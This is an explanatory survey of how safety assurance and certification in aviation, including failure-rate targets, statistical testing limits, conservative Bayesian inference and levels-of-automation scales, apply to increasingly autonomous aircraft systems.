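# Evaluating Assurance Approaches for Increasingly Autonomous Systems

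## What assurance is and why more autonomy makes it harder

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system has a required property such as safety. Engineers can produce it by proving theorems about software, analysing how a design could lead to an accident, stress-testing a prototype in simulation, or monitoring the finished product while it runs. Any such method, or set of methods, is an assurance approach. Civil aviation has relied on one combination of them for decades, with an excellent record in airline flying. That combination was developed for machines that do narrow jobs under a pilot's supervision. As machines take over decisions that pilots used to make, engineers and regulators need to know whether the old approach still justifies the same confidence, and whether any proposed replacement justifies more.

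### Basic terms, with an autopilot as the example

An autopilot keeps an aircraft on a chosen height and heading by moving its control surfaces. In *verification*, the engineers who built a new autopilot check that it meets its specification, for example by holding height to within the stated tolerance. In *validation*, they check that it does what pilots need it to do. The specification may have left out severe turbulence, in which case an autopilot could meet every requirement and still fail the pilots. *Certification* is a finding by an authorized body that the design complies with the applicable rules and standards. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper by a task force of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), distinguishes the three terms in the same way and reports that people in the field often use them interchangeably.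 Certification is also distinct from assurance, since an authority can certify a system on weak grounds and a manufacturer can have good grounds for trusting a system that fits no existing rule.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to an accident under the worst environmental conditions. For example, an aircraft is in a hazardous state if its autopilot has levelled off several hundred feet below the height the crew selected. This does no harm over the sea, but the aircraft will crash if there is a ridge ahead hidden by cloud. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be.

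### The conventional route to certification

Assurance for large passenger aircraft, which regulators call the transport category, follows the principle that the worse a failure's effect, the rarer the failure must be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is the current American statement of this principle and replaced a 1988 version. It appeared three days after the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that standardized the criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls and engines.

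Work starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems do and ask how each function could go wrong, in which phase of flight and in what weather. ARP4761A, from the standards body SAE International, describes the methods. For example, an autopilot could shut off in cruise with a clear warning, which would give the crew slightly more to do, or it could pitch the nose down just before touchdown, which could kill everyone on board. The engineers assign each of these failure conditions to a severity class. The class limits how often the condition may occur, as an average per flight hour over the life of every aircraft of the type.

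| Severity class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
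| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the last figure, one in a billion hours, from an overall objective of less than one accident in ten million hours, divided among a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. The hundred is a round guess, and the FAA treats all these numbers as a supplement to engineering judgment. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however low its estimated probability, with narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or need extremely rare conditions.

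These targets apply to transport aircraft. AIAA points out that general aviation and package delivery have different safety expectations. According to the engineering firm Lectromec, small aircraft have a simplified analysis standard, ASTM F3309, which requires only an appraisal of the design and its installation for a minor failure. But European regulators plan to hold even small electric air taxis to the billion-hour figure when they carry passengers over congested areas.

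Next, ARP4754B, SAE's guideline for developing aircraft and systems, assigns each function a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Engineers once found design mistakes by testing a system exhaustively, and they still can if the system is simple. In a highly integrated system, the FAA explains, either the states can't all be determined or the number of tests needed is impractical. Developers therefore follow a structured process that is more rigorous when a possible failure is more severe. The level sets how thoroughly they must look for mistakes but doesn't estimate how many remain.

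The standard for software is DO-178C, from the industry body RTCA. Developers write high-level requirements and refine them into a design and then into code, with a traceable link at each step, while reviewers examine the results. Testers derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level A they use a strict measure called modified condition/decision coverage. If the autopilot should disconnect when its sensors disagree or when the pilot presses a button, the tests must show that either condition can trigger the disconnection by itself. Safety engineers then return to the hazard assessment and show that the finished design meets each target, and the authority decides whether to approve it.

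### What "increasingly autonomous" means

The phrase "increasingly autonomous" comes from a committee that the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, convened at NASA's request. In *Testimony of John K. Lauber* (2015), the committee's co-chair told Congress about the introduction of "what we termed increasingly autonomous elements" into civil aviation. The committee's report, the National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), used the term for systems ranging from today's autopilots and remotely piloted aircraft up to, but deliberately not including, aircraft that need no pilot at all. Systems farther along this range perform more complex tasks, for longer, with substantially less human intervention. Researchers have since borrowed or built several scales to divide the range into levels.

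The committee placed adaptive or nondeterministic systems at the far end. An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings and may learn from experience. A nondeterministic system may respond differently to identical inputs. Besides trust, the committee named three other barriers as especially hard, all of which concern assurance directly: the certification process, verification and validation, and decisions made by adaptive or nondeterministic systems.

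### Where the conventional assumptions give way

*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of why traditional assurance is harder to apply as autonomy increases. Engineers at Honeywell and SRI International wrote it for NASA, using as their test case an airliner in which a machine takes over much of the work of one of the two pilots. They argue that assurance is a guarantee about the future, so it requires that people can predict what the system will do in the world and can, with enough effort, foresee nearly everything that might go wrong. Traditional aircraft systems meet those conditions because they operate in a constrained world of well-understood airflow, simple devices like flaps, and trained pilots and controllers who follow procedures.

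As autonomy increases, one of the first things lost is a complete set of requirements. An autopilot's requirements fit in a document because its job is narrow and the pilots do the rest. Pilots handle flight controls, fuel, radio, weather and procedure together, and much of what they know is tacit. An engineer who wants a machine to do this could try to write it all down, train the machine on pilots' behaviour, or give it a model of a whole flight and let it work out its actions in the air. Alves and colleagues expect written rules to be brittle in unforeseen circumstances, and a trained machine to be even more so. Engineers also have no requirements in the usual sense to test a trained machine against, only a set of examples. In *Assured Autonomy*, a workshop report that covers much more than aviation, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) likewise called the lack of clear requirements a significant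 bottleneck for verification.

One reply to this is to verify what the system must not do. The idea came up repeatedly at the NASA workshop that Brat, Davies and colleagues (2016) summarized in *Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation*. Alves and colleagues make it concrete with a model of "safe flight". The logic for deciding when to raise the landing gear may be intricate, but the safe-flight rule could simply be that the gear is up above 5,000 feet or 250 knots, except in an emergency. That rule is much easier to check. Someone still has to show that the whole set of rules is correct and complete, and Alves and colleagues concede that most of the safety argument would have to address this. The approach therefore reduces the problem of completeness but doesn't eliminate it.

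Predictability is hard to define, but regulators have protected it even when doing so makes control systems more complicated. Control laws have to change between slow flight in dense air and fast flight in thin air. A single adaptive law could cover the whole range, but manufacturers instead use as many as 30 separately certified laws, with complicated rules for blending them. Regulators are cautious partly because adaptive control played a part in the loss of one of NASA's X-15 rocket planes and its pilot, when one control surface had lost 80% of its effectiveness.

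A deterministic system can still be unpredictable in ways that matter to a passenger, although the 2014 committee's vocabulary encourages the view that nondeterminism is the problem. According to AIAA, a neural network may try actions at random while it is learning, but the finished controller will probably be deterministic and give the same response to the same state every time. However, a slightly different state can produce a drastically different response. Alves and colleagues mention an image classifier that switched from "stop sign" to "birdcage" after a change of a few pixels. Autonomy also makes the right-hand column of the severity table harder to use. A failure rate makes sense for a pump that wears out. For complex decision-making software, AIAA's task force considers that the severity classes still hold but that likelihood may no longer be an effective measure, and it suspects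 that no general substitute exists.

Conventional automation also relies on the pilot. It disconnects when it meets conditions beyond its certified capability, and safety assessors mostly assume that handing control back is safe. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot detected the problem and disconnected as designed. Pilots without airspeed data are supposed to hold pitch and thrust constant, but the pilot flying misread the situation, stalled the aircraft and kept it stalled until it hit the ocean, killing everyone on board.

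The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error. If the crew will recognize a warning and responding does not overload them, the analyst may assume they carry out the response, so the safety case includes no probability that they fail. If the pilot is replaced, designers therefore have no figure for how well the replacement must perform. Brat and colleagues also noted that nobody knows exactly how much humans contribute to safety. Yet AIAA describes today's aerospace systems as still relying largely on people to handle complex failures and events the designers never planned for.

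More autonomy also makes it harder for the pilot to take over, because a pilot understands the situation less well when a machine has been doing part of the reasoning. Alves and colleagues conclude that such a machine can't be allowed to disengage. It has to work for the entire flight, whereas some current analyses assume that a critical function is exposed to failure only during the few minutes of a landing. It also has to keep flying in conditions that nobody could certify as safe. On flight 447, a machine could have offered to hold the aircraft steady while the crew looked for the fault, but without airspeed data no one could have guaranteed the result. They propose still requiring a complete analysis but accepting weaker evidence for such emergencies. They recognize the danger that developers would use this concession to avoid strong certification in difficult cases that need it.

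Testing was already incomplete before systems became more autonomous, so engineers relied on coverage measures instead. These measures work for conventional software because its behaviour is in the code. A neural network's behaviour is in its numerical weights, so a test suite can exercise every line of the program and reveal little about what the network has learned. Alves and colleagues admit that the conventional approach as a whole has produced safe aircraft, but that no one really understands which parts of it are responsible. Seven years later, AIAA still found the measurable safety gained from process rigour "elusive", and judged that some verification methods give substantially stronger evidence than others. Engineers who replace one activity with another therefore have no settled way to say how much confidence they have gained or lost.

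More autonomy makes assurance harder for some systems than for others. Alves and colleagues suspect that the most plausible new systems will be conservative ones, built from ordinary requirements by ordinary engineering. They think a fairly straightforward assurance case will be enough for these systems. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. DO-178C also contains such an argument, but leaves it implicit.

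### Teams, planners and monitors

Three kinds of system raise these difficulties in different ways. One is the human-machine team, a group of people and machine agents that depend on one another to reach a shared goal. In a single-pilot cockpit, the machine might have to persuade a pilot who persists in a mistaken reading of the situation. Participants in the NASA workshop called teaming the largest barrier to standards for certifying increasingly autonomous systems.

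An automated planner is software that chooses and orders actions to reach a goal from a given state. Its search can take a long time or time out, which makes it less predictable. When it does find a plan, the plan's correctness depends on how valid and complete the planner's model of the world is, which Alves and colleagues consider tractable to check.

Runtime assurance uses a trusted monitor to watch a complicated, largely unproven function during operation and switch to a trusted backup when the system approaches a safety limit. An automatic collision avoidance system works in much the same way: it takes control, turns the aircraft away and then returns control. AIAA wants wider use of runtime assurance, especially for machine learning, but warns that an overcautious monitor will keep interrupting a function that is working properly.

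## Measuring whether one approach gives more assurance than another

"Higher assurance" can mean lower risk, stronger confidence in the same risk claim, wider coverage of hazards, or the same confidence at less cost. For example, the makers of an autopilot could make an accident less likely by adding a monitor that stops the aircraft descending below the selected height. They could prove mathematically that the existing code meets its specification, which leaves the aircraft unchanged but gives the authority better grounds for believing the safety claim. They could run a new hazard analysis and find a dangerous state that nobody had listed. Or they could buy a tool that writes test cases and reach the same confidence with a smaller team.

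Risk and confidence are the easiest to confuse, because people express both as probabilities. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues) separates a claim about safety from the confidence that the claim is true, since certainty is rarely possible. Strigini (2025) shows how much the remaining doubt can matter with an example in which 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of up to 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 10% doubt, so halving the doubt would halve the risk, while making the good models a hundred times safer would hardly change it.

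The Boeing 737 MAX shows why covering hazards is separate from showing that software meets its requirements. The aircraft's MCAS function could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and it was widely taken to be the main cause of two fatal crashes. While the investigations were still open, computer scientist John Rushby wrote on a page at SRI International that the software had, as far as anyone knew, behaved correctly according to its requirements. The mistakes were in the design of the system. More software testing would have raised confidence that MCAS met its requirements without making the aircraft any safer.

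An approach can also improve one of these things and worsen another. When engineers repair a fault, they probably make the system safer, but the repaired program is a new program, so its failure-free record starts again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a bad repair could do unlimited harm, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the software for a long time without a failure. Adding a safety monitor to a self-driving car may prevent accidents, but it doesn't make the car's safety any easier to demonstrate statistically. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness independently of the particular vehicle it monitors.

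Evaluators can't compare two approaches for safety-critical software by building systems with each and counting the failures, so they need another measure. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explains why counting doesn't work. Developers are supposed to have removed the faults before the final checks begin, and nobody expects a failure in service, so the count should be zero for both approaches.

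### Assurance efficacy

NASA researchers Neogi, Young and Dill proposed a measure for comparing assurance approaches in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*. They start from residual risk, which remains after a design is finished because engineers can't eliminate every hazard. During operation, an operator can either accept this risk or reduce it through a *mitigation*, an action taken during flight. For example, a drone that is about to leave its approved airspace could hold its position, return to its launch point or land at once.

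The assurance efficacy of a mitigation is how much it reduces the operational risk from a given hazard, compared with the same system without the mitigation. For Neogi and colleagues, risk combines the severity of the hazard, the likelihood that it occurs, the likelihood that it then leads to an accident, and how long the system is exposed to it. A mitigation can reduce any of these. The definition leaves open whether the reduction is a difference or a ratio, which can change how mitigations rank. Cutting a probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ is a larger reduction than cutting it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ when measured as a difference, but a smaller one when measured as a ratio.

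A mitigation's efficacy depends on the *architecture*, the arrangement of monitors and decision logic that triggers it. One monitor might trigger a landing well before the drone reaches the boundary, while another, designed to avoid false alarms, might trigger the same manoeuvre only at the last moment. The manoeuvre's efficacy may differ between the two. An evaluator can also compare architectures by holding the hazard and the set of mitigations fixed and asking which architecture uses the mitigations more effectively. A designer may still prefer the less effective architecture because it is simpler.

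Efficacy also depends on the hazard, and adding up reductions across hazards can mislead. Neogi and colleagues describe a case with two hazards and two mitigations but give no figures, so the risk scores below are invented. The deadly hazard can kill people, while the lesser hazard can only erode safety margins. The targeted mitigation acts mainly on the deadly hazard, and the broad one acts moderately on both.

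| | Risk from the deadly hazard | Risk from the lesser hazard | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 60 | 60 | |
| Targeted mitigation | 20, and no longer fatal | 55 | 45 |
| Broad mitigation | 35, and still fatal | 35 | 50 |

If only one hazard is present, the targeted mitigation is the better choice for the deadly hazard and the broad one for the lesser hazard. If both are present, the broad mitigation gives the larger total reduction in risk. However, it leaves people at risk of death, while the targeted mitigation limits the worst outcome to injuries or lost margins. The lesser hazard was never worse than that, so the extra reduction there may not deserve priority. Counting each point of deadly risk twice would favor the targeted mitigation by 85 to 75, but the ranking would then depend on the weight chosen.

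For this reason, assurance efficacy gives only a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs cannot be ranked against each other. Two mitigations are incomparable if they have no hazard in common. Mitigations for the same hazard may also be incomparable if one makes the hazard less severe and the other makes it less frequent. Even if both reduce risk by the same amount, Neogi and colleagues do not give them the same efficacy, because someone might then treat them as interchangeable.

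Neogi and colleagues are also wary of numerical risk estimates, because many of the systems exist only as concepts and nobody can validate an estimate of their risk. Unforeseen interactions, rare events, unknown operating conditions and errors that come with growing complexity also make traditional estimation methods suspect. They suggest looking instead at a mitigation's complexity, the uncertainty around it and how well it tolerates changed assumptions, which together may indicate whether its efficacy is high or low. They leave defining and validating these indicators to future work and report no measured efficacies, although flight tests on a small drone had begun.

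This is a useful way to compare mitigations, but it measures only risk reduction, which is part of what people mean by higher assurance. A proof that leaves the aircraft unchanged has no efficacy by this definition, however much confidence it adds. The authors partly address this by proposing that efficacy might also represent how hard a function is to assure. One simple, independent mitigation could then rate above several that need elaborate logic to choose between them. But this uses one name for two different quantities, since a simple mitigation may be very easy to assure and still remove little risk.

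### What failure-free testing can show

Confidence in a risk claim needs a different measure, such as a statistical confidence level. Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). If λ were 3/T, this probability would be e⁻³, or just under 5%, and at any higher rate it would be lower. So if the system has run for T hours without a failure, either its rate is below 3/T or an event with a probability below 5% has occurred. Statisticians say that the rate is below about 3/T with 95% confidence.

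A thousand failure-free hours therefore support a claim of about three failures per thousand hours. The target for a catastrophic failure of a passenger aircraft is 10⁻⁹ per hour, so supporting that claim would take 3/10⁻⁹, or three billion, failure-free hours. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340,000 years. A fleet of a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years with no failures and no changes to the system.

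Two papers from 1993 are the standard sources for this limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA used the same exponential model with a slightly different requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. They calculated that a test of one copy of the system would run for over a million years on average before the first failure. With ten copies, about the most they thought anyone could afford, it would take 114,000 years, and with ten thousand copies it would still take 114 years.

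Butler and Finelli then ruled out two apparent ways around the problem. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its first six bugs were removed. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written, ran a million inputs through them, and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict, because people make similar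 mistakes and some inputs are hard for everyone. A hundred years of testing could easily miss a shared fault that makes the real failure rate hundreds of times higher than the calculated one.

Systems that act rarely are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and a computer can run each test in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second.

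Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by *Bayesian inference*, which starts from a prior belief, expressed as probabilities, and updates it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts in complete ignorance and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to it surviving another t hours. When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give an even chance of another thousand. To have even odds of a billion more hours, the observer must already have seen a billion. A strong prior belief would help, but nearly all the confidence would have to come from it. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure after testing for a thousand must more or less believe, before testing starts, that the system can achieve the million.

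Butler and Finelli asked whether redundant software or formal verification, meaning mathematical proof about a program, produces more reliable systems. They concluded that experiments can answer this only for systems that fail more often than about once in ten million hours. Below that rate nobody can run the experiment, so the choice rests on extrapolating from less reliable systems or on reasoning without experimental data. Extrapolation could give the wrong answer, because an approach that does better on moderately reliable systems may do worse on highly reliable ones.

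Bishop and colleagues note that, for design faults, Western civil aviation authorities accept compliance with DO-178C instead of statistical evidence. Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, asks for two separate lines of evidence, one about how well the developers worked and another that includes statistical testing. It usually does so for systems with less extreme targets.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

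The most developed reply to the 1993 limit came from a group at City University London that includes Strigini himself. In this approach, the assessor tries to establish a good chance that the system contains no dangerous faults, rather than prove a tiny failure rate. "Fault-free" here means free of faults that would violate a safety requirement in the intended use, so a fault-free system may still have harmless bugs.

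Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act) in its life. An assessor could be 90% sure that it will never fail dangerously by showing that its probability of failure is no more than about 10⁻⁵ per demand. A 90% probability that the system is fault-free would give at least the same assurance for any number of demands, because a fault-free system never fails.

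Few people would accept that argument alone, because the remaining 10% might hide something terrible. Operating experience helps here. Let P be the prior probability that the system is fault-free, and let q be its chance of failing on each demand if it is faulty. After n demands without failure, the probability of surviving m more is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

Nobody knows q, and a guess could determine the result, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that gives the lowest prediction. That value is somewhere between 0 and 1. If q were close to 1, the fault would have caused a failure almost at once, so a clean record would practically prove the system fault-free. If q were close to 0, the fault would cause failures too rarely to matter. They prove that no other assumption about the faulty case gives a lower prediction. The method is called conservative Bayesian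 inference because its predictions can be wrong only by being too pessimistic, provided that P is sound.

Suppose the prior probability that a system is fault-free is 50%, and a fleet of cars runs for a year without the system failing. In the worst case, a fault would have had about a 41% chance of staying hidden that long. The probability that the system is fault-free is then 71%, and the probability of a second year without failure is 83%. An ignorant observer using Littlewood and Strigini's formula would put the probability of that second year at only 50%.

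Bishop and colleagues calculated the prior that an assessor needs for different lengths of future operation:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

With a prior of 86%, a safe record supports 90% confidence over ten times as much future operation. That operation provides more evidence, which justifies a further extension. Rushby's page at SRI International calls this step-by-step growth the best available explanation of how aircraft assurance works. However, as the bottom row of the table shows, extending to a hundred times the past operation requires a prior almost as high as the desired confidence, so the operating record contributes almost nothing.

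A growing fleet also uses up its allowance faster. If a factory delivers vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet's total driving grows with the square of time. The fleet then completes five times its past driving in only about 1.45 times the period that driving took, so one good year supports roughly the next year and a half. If the factory increases production, the supported period is even shorter.

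The gain can be small when the target is demanding. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied a version of the method to road tests of self-driving cars. The aim was 95% confidence that the cars kill no more people per mile than the average American driver. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Bishop and colleagues report that the Bayesian version could reduce this to 69 million miles. But the assessor must begin with 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target, and it is hard to see how anyone could get that confidence.

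### What the prior rests on

Strigini and Povyakalo offer two ways to justify a prior. A developer could show that the same organisation used the same process to build earlier products of similar difficulty, and that those products proved fault-free. Alternatively, the developer could show that the verification steps catch a known, high percentage of faults, estimate how many faults there were before verification, and calculate the chance that none remain.

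Both depend on records of how well development methods work, and Strigini and Povyakalo admit that such evidence is not widely available. A method's past success is also weaker evidence than it seems. For an observer with no prior view, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a method succeeds again after n successes in n attempts at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, that is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product falls short, even assuming that it resembles the earlier ones. One early version of the Space Shuttle's software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, though the developers of both were no doubt confident in their software.

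No one can be sure that the earlier products were fault-free either, because they may have failed too rarely for anyone to notice. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore claim a very low failure probability instead of zero. This works over short periods but can become absurd over long ones. If the assessor's bound is one failure in a thousand demands, the prediction never gets better than that, even after a billion safe demands. The developer has to keep gathering other evidence, for example from simulation or proof, to tighten the bound.

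A single dangerous failure shows that the system is not fault-free, and since the assessor assumed nothing favourable about a system with faults, the prediction no longer holds. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic, because operators do withdraw a supposedly fault-free product when it fails. The method suits a system that should never fail in its lifetime better than it suits a large fleet of cars, which will eventually have some accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

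Autonomy further weakens the prior confidence that a system is fault-free. Bishop and colleagues don't expect much confidence of this kind in a car that drives itself on any public road, because its control functions are complex and rely on machine learning. They think it is plausible for a simple safety monitor on a vehicle in a closed setting, such as a mine or a factory. The calculation also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, so a developer who keeps updating the software must show that each update leaves the system at least as safe as before. Rushby's page describes autonomous driving as relying on experience alone, with no prior assurance of the autonomous parts. Without that assurance, a million safe miles are only weak evidence that the next million will be safe.

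### Whether to put numbers on an argument

Specialists disagree about how far to quantify this kind of confidence. Littlewood and Strigini hold that if engineers quantify every other risk in a system, it is unreasonable to exempt the software. But the number usually has to come from an expert, and Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply it. People become good at judging probabilities when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and hardly ever learns their true failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the problem to one judgement, the prior, but an expert still has to make that judgement.

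An assumption that seems cautious can also make an assessor overconfident. An assessor with no information might assume that, if the system is faulty, every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This seems cautious because it implies that a faulty system fails on half of its demands on average. But a system that unreliable would fail almost immediately, so a short record without failures removes most of the assessor's doubt and leaves them far more confident than the worst case would justify.

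It is harder still to assign a probability to every piece of evidence and combine them into a figure for the whole argument. If a safety argument needs ten claims to be true and an assessor has 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion depends on how the doubts are related. It is about 60% if the doubts are independent, 95% if they all have the same cause, and 50% if no two claims could be false together. The individual probabilities don't show which case applies. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with redundant software, where a reassuring total depended on an assumption of independence that nobody could test.

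On the SRI International page, Rushby proposes instead to judge evidence by what it lets us know and reasoning by logic. An assessor first asks whether each piece of evidence is good enough to establish the claim resting on it. The assessor then checks the steps from those claims to the conclusion, each of which must hold outright, so that no later objection can overturn it. The assessor uses numbers only at the end, stating a degree of confidence that the system is free of faults and feeding it into the conservative calculation. For the current version of his approach, Rushby refers readers to papers on a framework called Assurance 2.0. Keeping probabilities out of the reasoning avoids the arithmetic with ten claims, but the final figure is still an expert's judgement and is open to the general doubts about expert judgement.

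### How the comparison changes with experience

Even with agreed numbers, which of two approaches is better can depend on how long the system has been operating. Strigini (2023) notes that proving a lower failure rate for the case where the main argument is right helps only in the long run. A backup argument, which limits how bad things can be if the main argument is wrong, reduces the early risk but later stops helping. The table extends his airliner example to show this. It starts from the original figures and changes one at a time, treating flights as independent.

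| | Risk on the first flight | Chance of an accident within 1,000 flights | Risk on the next flight after 1,000 safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10⁻³ | 10% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Good models improved from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10% | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Doubt cut from 10% to 1% | 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Bad models limited to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 1% | 92 × 10⁻⁷ |

Making the good models a hundred times safer does nothing for the first passengers, but it gives the lowest risk once a model has a long safe record. Limiting how dangerous the bad models can be gives by far the lowest risk on the first flight, but appears to give the highest risk on the thousand-and-first. The last column is misleading because it includes only models that have survived that long. A bad model that crashes once in a hundred flights will almost certainly have crashed by then and been excluded, while one that crashes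 once in ten thousand has probably survived and is still included. An evaluator who compared only models with safe records would give a lower rating to the approach that had prevented most of the accidents.

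## Choosing the levels of automation and the test cases

To find out whether a gain in assurance lasts as machines take over more work, an evaluator needs a scale for how much they have taken over. A *level of automation* is a step on such a scale, and it describes how a person and a machine divide a function. Existing scales serve different purposes, and the choice of scale affects which results are grouped together. The evaluator also has to choose which systems to test, and which faults and how many to plant in them, before anyone sees a result.

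### Scales that divide up the operator's work

Designers traditionally gave each task either to the operator or to the computer. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber explored levels in between, which could keep operators involved enough to understand what was happening. They split a task into four roles: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Each of their ten levels assigns every role to the operator, the computer or both. At the decision support level, for example, both suggest options, the operator chooses one, and the computer carries it out.

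The levels run from manual control to full automation, but the machine doesn't always do more of every task at a higher level. At level 6 the operator and the computer share the selection, while at level 7 the computer alone generates the options and the operator alone selects one. Endsley and Kaber also found that people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. Tests of normal operation alone would not have shown this. Ballin's *ARMD Strategic Thrust 6* (2016), a NASA roadmap for aviation autonomy, later listed all ten levels.

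Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a different scheme in 2000, with four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each class has its own range from low to high automation, so a system gets four levels instead of one. For example, a drone could measure and analyse the state of its battery without help but leave the decision to land entirely to a pilot.

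### Regulators' scales

The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators, has a scale for drones. Its levels run from 0 to 5 and depend on whether the person is inside the control loop, supervising it or outside it. EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* illustrates them with airspeed:

- At level 0, the pilot works the throttle without any measurement of airspeed.
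- At level 1, the machine displays the airspeed and its limits.
- At level 2, the pilot commands an airspeed and the machine adjusts the throttle.
- At level 3, the machine chooses the airspeed while the pilot supervises.
- At level 4, the machine alerts the pilot only if the airspeed passes a preset limit.
- At level 5, nobody expects the pilot to monitor airspeed or intervene.

A level of automation applies only within an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. A drone that manages its own speed in light wind may need a supervisor in gusts, so an evaluator has to specify the conditions as well as the level. *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) also assesses what the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulators each do at every level.

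The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, built its levels for artificial intelligence partly on the four classes of Parasuraman and colleagues. Its concept paper of March 2024 covers machine learning in every part of aviation, from cockpits to air traffic control. What varies is the authority left to the person:

- Levels 1A and 1B support a person who makes all the decisions. 1A helps with information and 1B with choosing between options.
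- At level 2A the system acts automatically, but the person can check every decision and step in at any time.
- At level 2B the system makes some decisions on its own, and the person shares authority with it.
- At level 3A the person can override the system only when an alert calls for it.
- At level 3B nobody is involved.

In the 2024 paper, EASA gave guidance only for levels 1 and 2. It also planned at first to refuse machine-learning components at development assurance levels A and B, the two most demanding, so an evaluator can't expect to find many approved examples in the most critical functions. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends the guidance to level 3. In September, EASA (2026) presented Asian and Pacific regulators with a scale that also has a level 0, for systems that process information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to decisions. According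 to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), the agency is moving toward separate requirements for each domain.

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) covers all aircraft, from drones to airliners, and classifies tasks by whether the automation can perform the task, whether the pilot must watch it, and whether the pilot can perform the task instead. *Assistive* automation only helps the pilot. *Supervised* automation performs the task while the pilot watches. *Alternative* automation needs no supervision while it is working, but the pilot takes over in conditions it can't handle. With *autonomous* automation, the pilot has no way to perform the task, so the automation must handle every possible operating condition. The FAA uses these categories to decide how reliable a system must be and what its pilot must know. It also objects to words such as "teaming",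 which EASA uses for level 2, because treating automation as a person can mislead pilots about what it can do.

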